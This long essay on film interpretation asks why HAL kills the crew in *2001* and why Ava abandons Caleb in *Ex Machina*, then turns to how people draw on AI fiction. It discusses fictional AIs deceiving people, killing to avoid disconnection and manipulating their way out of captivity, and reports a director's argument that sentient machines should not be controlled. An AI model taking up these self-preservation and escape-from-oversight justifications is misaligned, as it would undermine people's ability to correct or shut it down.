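A malfunction might have started the trouble, but it wouldn't explain what HAL was trying to do. There are signs of a malfunction, since HAL predicts a fault that nobody can find, and its twin disagrees with it. HAL also misstates a move in a chess game with Poole, saying "Queen to Bishop Three" when, as Filmsite points out, the move should be to Bishop Six, and it later admits to some "very poor decisions". However, the film never proves that HAL was wrong about the antenna, because Poole dies before anyone can see whether the unit fails. The killings also don't look like random errors. HAL hides what it learned by reading the astronauts' lips, waits until Poole is outside, and then removes the other people who could stop it.

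Self-defence explains more of the killings. They begin only after HAL has discovered the plan to disconnect it, and HAL tells Bowman that it can't allow this to happen. HAL also says it is afraid as Bowman removes its modules. In the study guide Shmoop's more suspicious reading of this scene, HAL will say anything to make Bowman stop. The killing of the three men in hibernation is harder to explain, because they had threatened nobody, though HAL may have expected Bowman to wake them. Self-defence also can't explain why HAL reported a faulty antenna before anyone had talked of disconnecting it.

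HAL explains its actions as loyalty to the mission. It tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, and it mentions its enthusiasm for the mission even while pleading for itself. In the television interview, it says that putting itself to the fullest possible use is all a conscious being can hope to do. But the deaths of the sleeping men count against this explanation. Bowman has told the BBC that they are the survey team, whose work will start near Jupiter. A computer devoted to the mission therefore had good reason to keep them alive, unless it thought it could manage without them.

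It is hard to tell whether HAL locks Bowman out from loyalty to the mission or in self-defence. A computer that feared disconnection would do this, but so would one that wanted to stay on only to complete the mission. HAL's statement that it is afraid is better evidence for self-defence, but only if viewers believe it.

The last explanation is that HAL's instructions contradicted each other. It was supposed to give the crew accurate information and also to hide the purpose of their journey. This explains the conversation about second thoughts well. HAL raises the subject it has to conceal, as if hoping that Bowman will guess, and reports the fault moments after he fails to. The recorded briefing confirms that HAL had a secret, but nobody in the film says that keeping it caused HAL any difficulty. HAL's voice is as calm as usual when it tells Bowman that it never gave the rumours about the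 Moon much credence, though it knew they were true.

Contradictory instructions best explain how the story begins, which the other explanations leave mostly to chance, but they don't by themselves explain the murders. The explanations fit together fairly well if keeping the secret caused HAL's error, the error led the astronauts to plan to disconnect HAL, and HAL killed to prevent it, whether for its own sake or the mission's. The film allows this sequence but doesn't establish that the secret caused the error.

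### Clarke's answer and its authority

Arthur C. Clarke developed the story with Kubrick and published his novel of the same name in 1968, shortly after the film came out. The novel supplies the explanation missing from the film. HAL's purpose is to relay information accurately, and its orders to deceive the crew create a conflict that Clarke describes much like a guilty conscience. HAL starts to make mistakes. Its thinking is much like a frightened human's, and it regards disconnection as death because it has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again.

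Clarke returned to the subject in his 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, which Peter Hyams filmed in 1984. HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, discovers that the conflicting orders made the computer paranoid. If the crew were dead, HAL could keep the secret without lying to anyone. An entry on *2001* in an online history of computers in film quotes Chandra's complaint in Hyams's film that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie". Chandra adds that HAL doesn't know how, which is a little hard to reconcile with its smooth remark about the rumours.

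If authors decide what is true in their stories, Clarke has settled the matter. The philosopher Kathleen Stock holds, with some qualifications, that what is true in a fiction is whatever its author intends the audience to imagine. Her view is attractive because telling a story is a way of communicating, and someone who ignores what the teller means hasn't understood the story. It also explains the snake on the bell-rope, because Conan Doyle meant Holmes to be right. Artificial minds pose no special difficulty for it, since an author can give a fictional computer a guilty conscience whatever real computers are like.

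HAL had two principal authors, which makes it harder to settle the question by appealing to authorial intent. In an interview that Joseph Gelmis published in 1970, Kubrick blamed HAL's behavior on the emotional crisis of a computer that couldn't accept evidence of its own fallibility. He didn't mention secret orders. Earlier plans were different, and Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces part of a draft script in which a second HAL encourages Bowman to disconnect the first, which has become "dangerously unreliable".

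Friend objects to tying truth in fiction to the author's intention in any way, because that excludes interpretations worth considering. Mark Twain apparently meant readers to laugh at Jim, the escaped slave, near the end of *Huckleberry Finn*. Readers today may imagine Jim suffering behind the comedy, and she doesn't think a philosophical theory should rule out that interpretation.

Gregory Currie argues that a claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that the story's "fictional author" believes it. This fictional author is an imagined teller whom the reader constructs from the work and from facts about the community it came from. Currie can therefore appeal to an author's beliefs without having to choose between Clarke and Kubrick. But to decide what the imagined teller of *2001* believes about HAL, a viewer has to go back to the same ambiguous scenes.

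In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that readers should judge a poem by the poem itself. A poem shows any intention the poet carried out, and his statements about one he failed to carry out tell us about him, not the poem. This argument is quite strong when applied to *2001*, because Kubrick could have included a line blaming HAL's orders, as Hyams did, and chose not to.

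But a work does not always show which of its details are part of the story. When HAL misstates its chess move, the mistake may be an early sign of its breakdown or just a slip in the script, and the scene would look the same either way. Kubrick was a keen chess player, which makes an early sign of breakdown more likely, but that is a fact about him, not the film. Wimsatt and Beardsley allowed critics to use public knowledge about language and culture, and it is hard to say why they should exclude public knowledge about the director.

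Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967), arguing that critics who appeal to an author are trying to limit a text to one final meaning. He thought a text was a mixture of many earlier writings that come together only in the reader. This fits HAL, whom viewers interpret through older stories of rebellious creations. Yet some interpretations are wrong, such as the one about the missed promotion. If the film rules them out, readers are less free than Barthes suggests.

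In a 1973 essay on television, the cultural theorist Stuart Hall argued that producers encode a message in a programme but cannot guarantee how viewers will decode it. A viewer who takes the meaning as the producers intended makes a dominant reading. One who accepts it in general but makes exceptions for her own circumstances makes a negotiated reading. One who understands the intended meaning but interprets the message within a different framework makes an oppositional reading. Hall's example was a news report about limiting wages for the good of the nation. A worker might agree with the policy but still strike for better pay (a negotiated reading), or might take "national interest" to mean "class interest" (an oppositional reading).

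Applying this to HAL takes some guesswork. A dominant reading might be that HAL has become a danger and Bowman is right to disconnect it. In a negotiated reading, a viewer might agree but also blame the officials who gave HAL its secret orders. An oppositional viewer might see a worker whose employers made it lie and whose colleagues plotted to kill it when the strain began to show.

Hall's best argument is that viewers often disagree because of their experience and social position, not just through carelessness. But he was describing how people receive messages, and we can't learn which of three readings of HAL is true in the story just by describing them. His categories also require an intended meaning for audiences to accept or resist. News programmes usually have one, but Kubrick's film is much less clear about HAL, and two critics could easily disagree about which reading is dominant.

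### Can a sequel change the earlier film?

A viewer who said in 1968 that nobody knew why HAL acted as it did seems to have been right, but one who says so after watching *2010* seems to have missed something. Philosophers have argued about a similar case. Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes in 1893 and later brought him back, and they disagree about whether a reader in 1893 was right to say that Holmes was dead. Both Aesthetics for Birds and Tillman (2014), in *The Matter of Serial Fictions*, discuss this case.

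In Tillman's summary, Andrew McGonigal answers that the claim is true relative to a body of work that includes the death but excludes the later stories, and false relative to the whole series. Lee Walters, in *Serial Fiction, The End?*, thinks philosophers can explain such cases without making truth relative to a body of work. Others compare a serial to a person, who can change over time and still be the same person.

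The result of Lewis's rule depends on which story we apply it to. For the 1968 film alone, Chandra's explanation in the 1984 film is irrelevant. If we treat the two films as a single story, his explanation becomes part of what the storytellers report, and it is true in that story that contradictory orders drove HAL to kill. Adding Clarke's novels creates contradictions. In the novel *2010*, the orders come from Heywood Floyd, the official in charge of the mission, while in the 1984 film they come from the White House and Floyd is innocent.

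Lewis described two methods for deciding what is true in an inconsistent story. His example was Dr Watson's war wound, which Conan Doyle placed sometimes in the shoulder and sometimes in the leg. Under the first method, a claim is true in the story only if it is true in every consistent version of it. We can then say that HAL received contradictory orders, but not who gave them. Under the second, which Lewis came to prefer, a claim is true if it is true in at least one consistent version. "Floyd was responsible" and "Floyd was not responsible" are then each true, but the two can't be combined into one true claim, because no consistent version contains both.

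Under minimal departure, viewers carry facts from an earlier story into a later one. Ryan points out that Luke Skywalker is still Darth Vader's son in the seventh *Star Wars* film, even though viewers could learn this only from an earlier episode. Likewise, viewers of *2010* can assume that HAL killed Poole. The principle doesn't require them to carry Chandra's explanation back into *2001*.

Readers who rely on the author's intention need to know whether he already had it when he made the original. Clarke had already blamed the conflicting orders in 1968, so the explanation in his sequel could be what he meant all along. But the sequel can't establish what Kubrick intended, because he did not make the second film. Wimsatt and Beardsley would have to treat *2010* as a separate work, whose account of HAL may be perceptive but has no special authority. Hall would probably treat the sequel as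 one more influence on how people decode the original. A researcher could measure that influence by comparing the interpretations of viewers who have seen *2010* with those of viewers who haven't.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2022) argue in *Elusive Fictional Truth* that some things are true in a story by default, but only while nobody has drawn attention to an alternative. A viewer of *2001* might assume that HAL's orders were consistent, because people who build spaceships normally check such things. Once Chandra has raised the possibility in the sequel that they weren't, the viewer can no longer take this for granted, even when rewatching the first film.

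The 1968 film *2001* doesn't say why HAL killed the crew, and a sequel can't change that. But *2001* and its sequel, *2010*, do give a reason when taken together. Two people who disagree about HAL's motive may therefore both be right, if one is talking about *2001* and the other about the series.

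## Why viewers disagree about Ava at the end of Ex Machina

In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, Robinson (2015) asked Garland whether he might continue Ava's story, and Garland dismissed the idea. A sequel explained HAL's behaviour, but viewers who want to know why Ava left Caleb behind have to work it out from the film, especially its last few minutes.

### The last minutes

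Caleb has secretly reprogrammed the house so that its doors open in a power cut, and Ava walks out of her rooms. Nathan orders her back. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she obeys, he says yes, and she attacks him. According to the plot summary in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan cuts off her left forearm. Kyoko, a silent android servant, stabs him in the back. Nathan disables Kyoko, and Ava stabs him twice more.

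Caleb wakes after Nathan knocked him out and asks Ava what happened. She says only, "Will you stay here?" He repeats, "Stay here?" The audience never hears her speak again. She replaces her arm with one from an older android, covers her body with artificial skin and gets dressed. Then she takes Nathan's keycard and leaves through a glass door, which locks behind her. Caleb shouts for her, and the transcript marks some of what he shouts as inaudible. As she leaves the house, Ava looks back over her shoulder and smiles. She boards the helicopter that was meant to take Caleb home and later disappears into a city crowd.

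The screenplay (a copy is hosted on Hugging Face) differs from the film in two ways that affect how we judge Ava. Caleb answers "Okay" when she asks him to stay, so he has at least agreed to wait, and she doesn't smile. In both versions, Ava only has to let a door close to trap him. Nathan had told Caleb on his first day that Caleb's card would open some doors and not others. Caleb had also planned to do much the same to Nathan, leaving him to wake up locked in his house after Caleb and Ava had gone.

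### Manipulator, prisoner or child

The least sympathetic interpretation is that Ava used Caleb and dropped him when she no longer needed him. Filmsite's *Greatest Film Scenes* presents this as fact, and it is also Nathan's opinion. He compares Ava to a rat in a maze who could escape only by using her imagination, sexuality and manipulation. On a podcast about the film, Wright and Nelson argue that Nathan built a mind without a conscience.

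The film gives plenty of evidence that Ava manipulates Caleb. She tells him she wants to be with him, then leaves without him. But a prisoner may manipulate someone she also likes. In the essay *Ghosting In The Shell*, Adam Elkus compares Ava to Jane Austen's heroines, who have to charm suitors to escape ruin and may still be fond of them. He adds that Nathan defined intelligence as the ability to manipulate people and then built a test that rewarded it. We can learn little from the result about what else Ava is capable of.

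One line also counts against the idea that Ava feels nothing. In a recording that Nathan plays for Caleb, she asks Nathan, "Is it strange to have made something that hates you?" Nathan had just told her that Caleb could see them but not hear them, so she can't have said it to win Caleb's sympathy. She may have had another reason, but hatred is the obvious one.

Garland thinks of Ava as a prisoner entitled to escape. In JoBlo's *Exclusive 1:1 Interview* (2015), he says he has no ethical problem with her using Caleb to get out, because to her Caleb is the jailer's friend, who may or may not be trustworthy. Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, says in SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending* that Ava is no villain, because she would otherwise have been killed. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, Garland applies his view of Ava to real machines, saying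 that if they were sentient, they would have rights and people shouldn't try to control them.

Self-preservation is a better defence for killing Nathan than for abandoning Caleb. By the time Ava leaves, Nathan is dead and she can take his keycard, so leaving Caleb was self-preservation only if he was dangerous too. He might have been, since he knew she was an AI and could have told other people.

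Garland told JoBlo that Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava, imagined that Ava really was connecting with Caleb until he gave a wrong answer, and that Ava then decided to rely on herself. Garland thinks Ava never loved Caleb, but he found Vikander's argument beautiful. He remembered the wrong answer as coming in their third session, but in the released film it comes in the fifth, just after Ava has shown that she can tell when Caleb is lying. She asks whether she might be switched off, and he says he doesn't know. His answer gives her a reason to doubt him, though he later defies Nathan to free her, which ought to have restored some of her trust.

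Garland gave a less flattering defence on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Alex Garland*, 2020). He asked Fridman to imagine a friend stabbed by a 15-year-old whose parents were addicts and who had been addicted himself since he was ten. Learning the boy's history would change how we felt about him, but it would also make us wary of electing him president. Garland believes nothing in Ava's design inclines her to do harm. But humans imprisoned her from the start, and he doubts she would make a great president either.

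Elkus considers a related possibility, that Ava is a "sophisticated child" who doesn't understand the gravity of what she is doing to Caleb. She is young. She tells Caleb that she is "one", without giving a unit, and that she has never met anyone except Nathan. But she knows captivity better than anything else, so it seems more likely that she learned from Nathan how to treat people than that she didn't realise what a locked door would mean for Caleb.

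### A woman in a locked room

Other viewers think Ava's female body matters as much as her artificial mind. Reverse Shot's *The Right to Choose* describes an uncomfortable difference in power even between Ava and the well-meaning Caleb, and suggests that she may be using sexuality and manipulation to even it out. The reviewer thinks Caleb would have the same doubts about her if she were human.

Kyle Buchanan put a similar interpretation to Garland in *Does Ex Machina Have a Woman Problem*. He suggested that Nathan's world values Ava by how men respond to her, and that her ideas about sexuality come from magazine pictures Nathan gave her. He also thought she was sceptical of the body Nathan had put her in. Garland answered that the patriarchy obviously exists, so it didn't interest him as a subject. He was more interested in the moment when Caleb stops trying to find out what is going on in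 Ava's head. He wondered whether the audience stops too, and whether men stop while women carry on.

In The Austin Chronicle's *The Human Condition* (2015), Garland says "there are no women in the film", because Ava only appears to have a gender. That may be true of her mind, but Nathan and Caleb still treat her as a woman, and she has to plan her escape with that in mind. Grantland's *Faces in the Crowd* calls her femininity a tactic.

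The New Statesman objects that the film has to objectify Ava in order to criticise men who do so, showing her naked while the men keep their trousers on. This criticises the film-makers but doesn't explain what Ava wanted. Her captivity does suggest a motive. If she sees Caleb as another man who will expect something from her, his help gives her little reason to take him along. This explains the locked door better than the claim that she had to save her life, and it doesn't require her to hate him.

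### What a smile can prove

In Grantland's *Alex Garland Is Not God*, Vikander says it all depends on whether you think Ava is conscious. Garland thinks she is, because she smiles when nobody is there to see it. He told Fridman that Ava is good, whereas HAL is a neutral machine that only needs to complete its mission. After all the film's talk about tests, he considered the smile the best available indication of what was going on inside her, but he suspected that many people had taken it for an evil smile. Much later he made the same argument to Entertainment Weekly, and Bleeding Cool's *Ex Machina Director Shares His Take on the Film's Ending* quotes his conclusion: "So then, it must be conscious."

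Elkus quotes an earlier version of this argument and takes it to mean that Garland believes Ava is evil, which is almost certainly a misreading. In the remark Elkus quotes, Garland says only that someone who smiles when she thinks no one is watching is about as close as she can come to her "true self", not that this self is bad. He had already said in *Machine anxiety* (2015), an interview from the month before the American release, that his allegiances were with Ava, not the humans.

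Elkus's objection to the argument is better than his account of Garland's opinion. He accuses Garland of inconsistency, because Garland interprets Ava's smile as he would a human's even though her mind is supposed to be quite unlike ours. He also accuses Garland of projecting something onto Ava, as Caleb and Nathan do. Elkus was attacking the idea that the smile reveals wickedness, but his objection applies equally to the idea that it reveals consciousness.

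Garland's argument has some force. If Ava smiles when there is nobody to fool, she probably isn't smiling to fool anybody, though that motive fits most of her earlier behaviour. But Nathan might have built a face that smiles whenever she reaches a goal, whether or not she feels anything, or she might be practising for the people she is about to meet. Viewers also can't be sure that she thinks she is alone. The house is full of cameras, and in the screenplay Caleb's monitors are still working as she climbs the stairs to leave.

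Garland gave a reason for caution when he told Fridman that people are terrible judges of consciousness because they are so quick to project it onto things. He said that someone whose computer is playing up may even feel that it is being malevolent.

Even if Ava's smile proves that she is conscious, she could still be cruel. People smile after a successful crime as well as after a narrow escape. Vikander's question is still important for deciding whether Ava can suffer or be glad.

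Garland thinks that Ava's mind differs from ours in one way. He told Robinson that human motives are often unconscious, but that Ava could simply tell anyone who asked why she was angry or scared. If he is right, she would be an ideal person to ask Anscombe's question "Why?", provided that she chose to answer truthfully. He was more cautious about real machines, and expects a self-aware AI to be hard for us to understand, much as we know that a dog has a mind without knowing what it is like to be one.

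### The view through Ava's eyes

Garland wrote and filmed a shot that would have shown some of this difference. In the screenplay, Ava meets the helicopter pilot in a meadow, and the film cuts to her point of view. Facial recognition markings flutter around the pilot's face, and when he opens his mouth, the audience hears low pulses of noise instead of words.

Vikander and Isaac described the shot in Den of Geek's *Ex Machina Had a Freaky Alternate Ending*. Isaac said it might make a viewer think, "Oh she was lying!" But he added that Ava could perceive the world differently from us and still be conscious.

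His second thought is better. Human hearing also begins with vibrations and nerve signals, and a film that showed only those would make any human conversation look alien. The pulses don't reveal whether Ava understood Caleb or cared about him. The screenplay describes similar pulses when Kyoko puts her lips to Ava's ear, as if telling her a secret, so the androids' exchange need not be cold or empty.

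Garland cut the shot partly because audiences would probably have drawn the harsher conclusion anyway. He told Den of Geek in 2020 that it was "a bit cute" and too leading, and that viewers who already thought Ava was a cold robot would have become more certain of it. He also said the unfinished effects hadn't looked right. In the same interview, he rejected the idea that Ava has no empathy, saying she might have empathy for Kyoko even if she has none for the people who locked her up.

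Ava may have empathy for other machines, but the screenplay also contains evidence that any such empathy is limited. As Ava takes a section of skin from an older android named Jade, Jade turns her head and their eyes meet. Ava carries on, and when she has finished she closes the cabinet door on Jade.

### Whose side the audience takes

In *Engaging Characters* (1995), the film scholar Murray Smith distinguishes two things that people often combine when they say they "identify" with a character. Alignment is the access a film gives viewers to a character by following what the character does and revealing what they think. Allegiance is the sympathy viewers feel when they judge a character favourably. A film can align viewers with a murderer without leading them to approve of him.

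*Ex Machina* mostly aligns its audience with Caleb. Viewers arrive at the house with him, learn about Nathan's plans when he does, and see him cut open his arm to check that he isn't a robot. Garland said in *Machine anxiety* that the audience should largely share Caleb's loyalties and fears. Yet he told JoBlo that the camera is "subtly always" with Ava. Both could be true if he meant that the film follows Caleb while gradually moving the audience's sympathy towards her.

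At the end, the camera goes with Ava. In the screenplay, it looks in from the garden as Caleb shouts behind thick glass, and he can't be heard on Ava's side. The released film keeps the idea that we can see Caleb but not hear him, though it also goes back inside, where he is crying. Viewers who stay loyal to Caleb watch him lose everything, while those who have already sided with Ava follow her outside and may hardly notice him. *Ex Machina*, a review in the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, suggests that some people may side with Ava while wondering whether they would feel safe alone with her.

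Smith's distinction also helps explain the missing shot. It would have increased viewers' alignment with Ava by bringing them closer to her experience than anything else in the ending, but Garland feared that they would lose sympathy for her, which would have weakened their allegiance.

Viewers may also interpret Ava's face partly from the shots around it. The Soviet film-maker Lev Kuleshov is said to have combined one shot of an actor's blank face with shots of soup, a coffin and other things. Audiences supposedly saw hunger or grief in the same expression and praised the acting. The original footage is lost, and modern attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley recreated it in 1992 and did not find the effect. Daniel Barratt and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Kuleshov Effect Really Exist?*, showed 36 people 24 short sequences in which neutral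 faces appeared with different emotional scenes. For each emotion, people chose the matching label more often than any other, so some such effect probably exists.

Viewers can read Ava's face in different ways. In the screenplay, her expression is "unreadable" when she looks at Kyoko's body. Her smile is less ambiguous than a blank face, but viewers still have to decide what she is smiling about. They may see gloating if they are thinking of Caleb behind the glass, or joy if they are thinking of the world outside. Researchers could easily test this by showing the smile to some people after a scene of Caleb and to others after a scene of the outside world.

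The film-makers also gave the audience conflicting signals about Ava from the beginning. In WYPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), Garland says he used sound to give her a "slightly nursery" quality to make her seem innocent, and wanted viewers gradually to stop thinking of her as a machine. But she also seems slightly wrong, because Vikander made her movements a little too perfect and the editors removed many of her blinks. Uplifting music plays over the ending. Alleva (2015), reviewing the film for the Catholic magazine Commonweal, couldn't see why the ending should give him a glow, and asked what was being liberated "besides circuits and plastic". He wondered whether Garland was trying to make the audience as smitten with Ava as Caleb is.

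Garland said in Gizmodo's *Director Alex Garland Explains Why Ex Machina Is So Disturbingly Sexy* that he had deliberately put obstacles, including Ava's gender and attractiveness, between the audience and the question of what she is thinking.

### Why the ending changes so few minds

Garland told Buchanan that perhaps half of a story comes from the person who tells it, and half from the audience's wishes, interests and experience. He similarly told Fridman that reactions to the film depended on what people "took into the film". That includes other films they have seen. Hill points out in *Alex Garland's Directorial Debut Is Still A Timely Reminder* that stories that put a robot's mind on trial usually end by vindicating the robot. A viewer who has seen many of these stories may expect Ava to deserve her freedom, while one who thinks first of *The Terminator* may expect her to be dangerous.

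The inverse planning formula shows how two such viewers can watch the same ending and still disagree. Suppose they consider three possibilities: Ava is hostile to humans, she wants freedom and sees Caleb as a risk, or she wants freedom and gives Caleb no thought. They agree on how likely she would be to leave him locked in under each possibility, but they start with different expectations about which one is true. The numbers in this example are invented.

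| What Ava is after | Chance that she would leave Caleb locked in | First viewer, before and after | Second viewer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to humans | 0.9 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| Freedom, with Caleb as a risk | 0.6 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Freedom, with no thought for Caleb | 0.8 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.35 |

The calculation is the same as for the household robot. The first viewer's products are 0.54, 0.12 and 0.16, which add up to 0.82. The second viewer's are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.24, which add up to 0.69. The first viewer's new probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because they are rounded.

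The ending has done little to resolve the two viewers' disagreement. Each still favours the explanation they started with, and the gap between them on whether Ava is hostile has grown slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. Neither has reasoned badly. Ava would probably leave the door locked under all three explanations, so the locked door is weak evidence for choosing between them.

Ava's smile doesn't help much either, since she might smile on her way out whichever of these motives she had. A look back at Caleb would be better evidence, because she probably wouldn't look back if she gave him no thought. Filmsite does caption one of its stills "One Last Look at Caleb". But she might look back whether she hated him or feared him, so the two viewers could still disagree about which she felt.

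Elkus finds a similar problem in everything Ava and Caleb say to each other. They talk through glass, under surveillance, and Ava's survival depends on making a good impression. Elkus therefore doubts that Ava could have shown she was sincere, even if she had been.

A different final scene could have led the two viewers to agree about Ava's motive. Suppose that Ava, once safely in the city, sent an anonymous message saying that a man was trapped in Nathan's house. Suppose also that the chance of her doing this was 0.01 if she was hostile, 0.3 if she had seen Caleb as a risk, and 0.05 if she had given him no thought. The probability that she had seen him as a risk would then be 0.73 for the first viewer and 0.89 for the second. They could still disagree about whether she had been right to leave him there.

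## Why people turn to fiction when they think about real AI

Viewers interpret Ava partly through other films, and many people interpret news about AI the same way. In September 2026, after insiders at AI companies had warned that the technology could kill everyone, NPR devoted an episode of *Cineplexity* to films about killer AI. Jacob Coxon, an AI whistleblower, had told Scott Detrow, one of the speakers, in an interview that a rogue system could "utterly dominate us". This made Detrow think of *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines have conquered humanity and keep people dreaming while using their bodies as batteries.

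Detrow took from *The Terminator* the lesson that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill us, but he didn't treat the films as forecasts. He said AI was nowhere near seizing nuclear silos. Geoff Brumfiel complained that the human batteries in *The Matrix* make no thermodynamic sense. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, whose makers knew they were a bad idea but feared that someone else would build them first. The films gave the speakers a vivid picture of the danger, but the history of the bomb better explained why people might build something they fear.

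In the same month, *AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site topontiki.gr, introduced similar warnings by retelling *Terminator 2*. Skynet becomes self-aware, people try to switch it off, and it launches nuclear weapons. The article then says that nobody claims to have built Skynet, but that developers may build systems before they know how to control them, which it calls the real worry.

### Sixty interviews in Budapest

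Vicsek and Pinter could see how often people bring up films without being asked, which a programme about films can't show. They interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none worked in IT.

Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers began by asking students what AI and robots brought to mind, and also asked them to describe a very good future and a very bad one, typically 50 to 100 years ahead. They asked separately what students expected to happen, so they could tell whether a student who described a robot dictatorship was afraid of one or was just good at making up stories.

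Fifty of the 60 students referred to science fiction unprompted. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected by science fiction may still draw on it. That is reasonable as long as "draw on" doesn't mean "believe", since a person can mention *The Terminator* in order to reject it. The questions also partly explain why as many as 50 students mentioned science fiction, because they called for the worst imaginable future, which few everyday conversations do.

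Six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Several said films exaggerate because they need conflict to attract an audience.

Vicsek and Pinter base their approach on the work of William Gamson, who studied how people talk about politics. Gamson thought people select material from the media and use it in conversation, along with their own experience and what they hear from others. This approach examines how people use a film they already have in mind, and leaves the question of whether the film changes their attitudes to surveys and experiments.

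### What people do with a film

The simplest use of a film is as shorthand. When asked to picture a bad future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students abbreviated their answers like this and relied on the interviewer to know the rest. This saves time but can be ambiguous, since *The Matrix* could stand for rule by machines, life in a false reality, or both.

The idea of shorthand comes from earlier British research on other technologies. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) describes 20 focus groups in England and Wales, in which 133 participants discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. Participants named more than 40 books and films. "Frankenstein" came up spontaneously in about half of the groups, often as a quick way to express unease about scientists who create life or cross boundaries. But one woman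 mentioned "Frankenfoods" because she found the fears about GM crops ridiculous, so merely counting references to Frankenstein would have misclassified her as a worried consumer.

People also use fiction as shorthand for the AI they have now. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from members of the public. One person compared it to the magic mirror in *Snow White* because its answers can be vague. Another thought of WALL-E, the small robot in the 2008 film of that name, trying very hard to do the right thing.

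A film can also provide a narrative template, a familiar plot with its roles and turning points. One student imagined everything in flames, people running away, a war between humans and robots, a robot dictatorship, and survivors living in smaller civilisations. He thought this probably came from a film, but he didn't know the title. Unlike a title used as shorthand, which both people must recognise, a template can still help someone who has forgotten where it came from.

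Vicsek and Pinter consider templates more important than shorthand, because a template makes some futures easier to describe than others. The evidence for templates is less direct. A researcher can count film titles, but has to judge whether a plot came from a film when no title is given. Wars and dictatorships also happen in real life, so a student could invent a robot dictatorship by replacing human dictators with machines.

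Other students used films as thought experiments, to explore a possibility without predicting it. One said that people need to feel they are doing something, and used the idle humans in *WALL-E* to show what life might be like if machines did everything. Another recalled films in which a human and a machine become emotionally attached, and said she couldn't imagine feeling such a connection herself. Neither student needed the film to be realistic. The first made a claim about human needs, which we can check against the experience of people who have lost their jobs or retired. Citing the humans in *WALL-E* as proof of what automation does to people, however, would be using fictional evidence.

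TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* likens science fiction to a rehearsal for technologies that don't exist yet. A rehearsal is useful only if the real event is similar, and viewers can't learn from a film whether the real technology will resemble it.

People who develop AI use fiction in some of the same ways. In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) argue that fiction gives developers familiar terms for half-formed ideas. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called AI the technology people had always wanted and said science fiction had long been talking about it. They object that Altman treated the stories as predictions of a product and ignored how they use AI to comment on society. His remark also shows that references to science fiction can make AI attractive as well as frightening.

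### Knowing The Terminator at second hand

Most of the students didn't like science fiction, and those who said films had influenced them usually couldn't name more than one or two. One man told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A woman who didn't watch science fiction knew about machine takeovers from other people and from internet jokes.

News coverage has spread the image too. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk. She recalls that when the institute began talking about the subject, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". More recently, ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) told readers it was the perfect time to turn to films and series in which AI takes over the world.

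Someone who knows *The Terminator* only from jokes and pictures may have a much simpler idea of it than someone who has watched it. She can tell from a picture of a metal skeleton with red eyes that the machine is dangerous, but not that Skynet attacked after people tried to switch it off. If she says that Skynet hates humans, she isn't interpreting a scene, so a close reading of the film won't explain where she got the idea.

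Real AI products may also remind people of fiction because their makers drew on it when designing them. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, told TechRadar that companies have designed AI personas with existing stories in mind and even trained them on those stories. She is not surprised that people then feel they have met the artificial beings of science fiction. But if a chatbot talks like a film character because it learned from film characters, the resemblance is poor evidence that the film was right about AI.

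### The imagination gap

The students had much more trouble imagining good futures. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and that every country would be safer, but didn't explain how. Others imagined robots that cook and wash the dishes, or homes they could control by voice. The most common theme was ease. Only a few students mentioned positive examples from fiction (*Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*). Some borrowed from the pleasant early scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

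Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about, while fewer said the same of the good one. The researchers also compared these statements with how much each student said about each future and how vividly. One man said he found the good future easier to imagine because he thought it more likely and wanted it to happen. Those are reasons to hope for it, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some students confused hoping for a future with finding it easy to imagine.

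The imagination gap is different from pessimism. Although students could describe disasters such as a robot war in detail, they generally thought that moderately good futures, with robots helping around the house, were more achievable.

Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of positive templates. Some students said much the same, and one said that a world where everyone is happy offers less potential for drama. But people may find almost any disaster easier to describe than almost any utopia, whatever films they have seen. Vicsek and Pinter asked only about AI and robots, so their study can't separate these explanations. If students had just as much trouble imagining a very good future for cities or medicine, a lack of hopeful robot films would be a less convincing explanation.

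In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis mention stories about good futures with AI. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent machines live alongside humanoid species for more than 9,000 years. In the television series *Star Trek: Discovery*, the crew accepts the ship's computer as a person. These stories may do little to help students because they don't spread through jokes and news pictures as *The Terminator* does. If so, writing more of them would make little difference unless many people came across them.

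The British focus groups seem at first to contradict the idea of an imagination gap. Hughes and Kitzinger found that participants often took the hopes in science fiction more seriously than the fears. Participants pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, and some looked forward to cars that would park for them. When the discussion turned to swarms of murderous microscopic robots, one woman laughed and asked why the robots didn't get into the car through the air vents.

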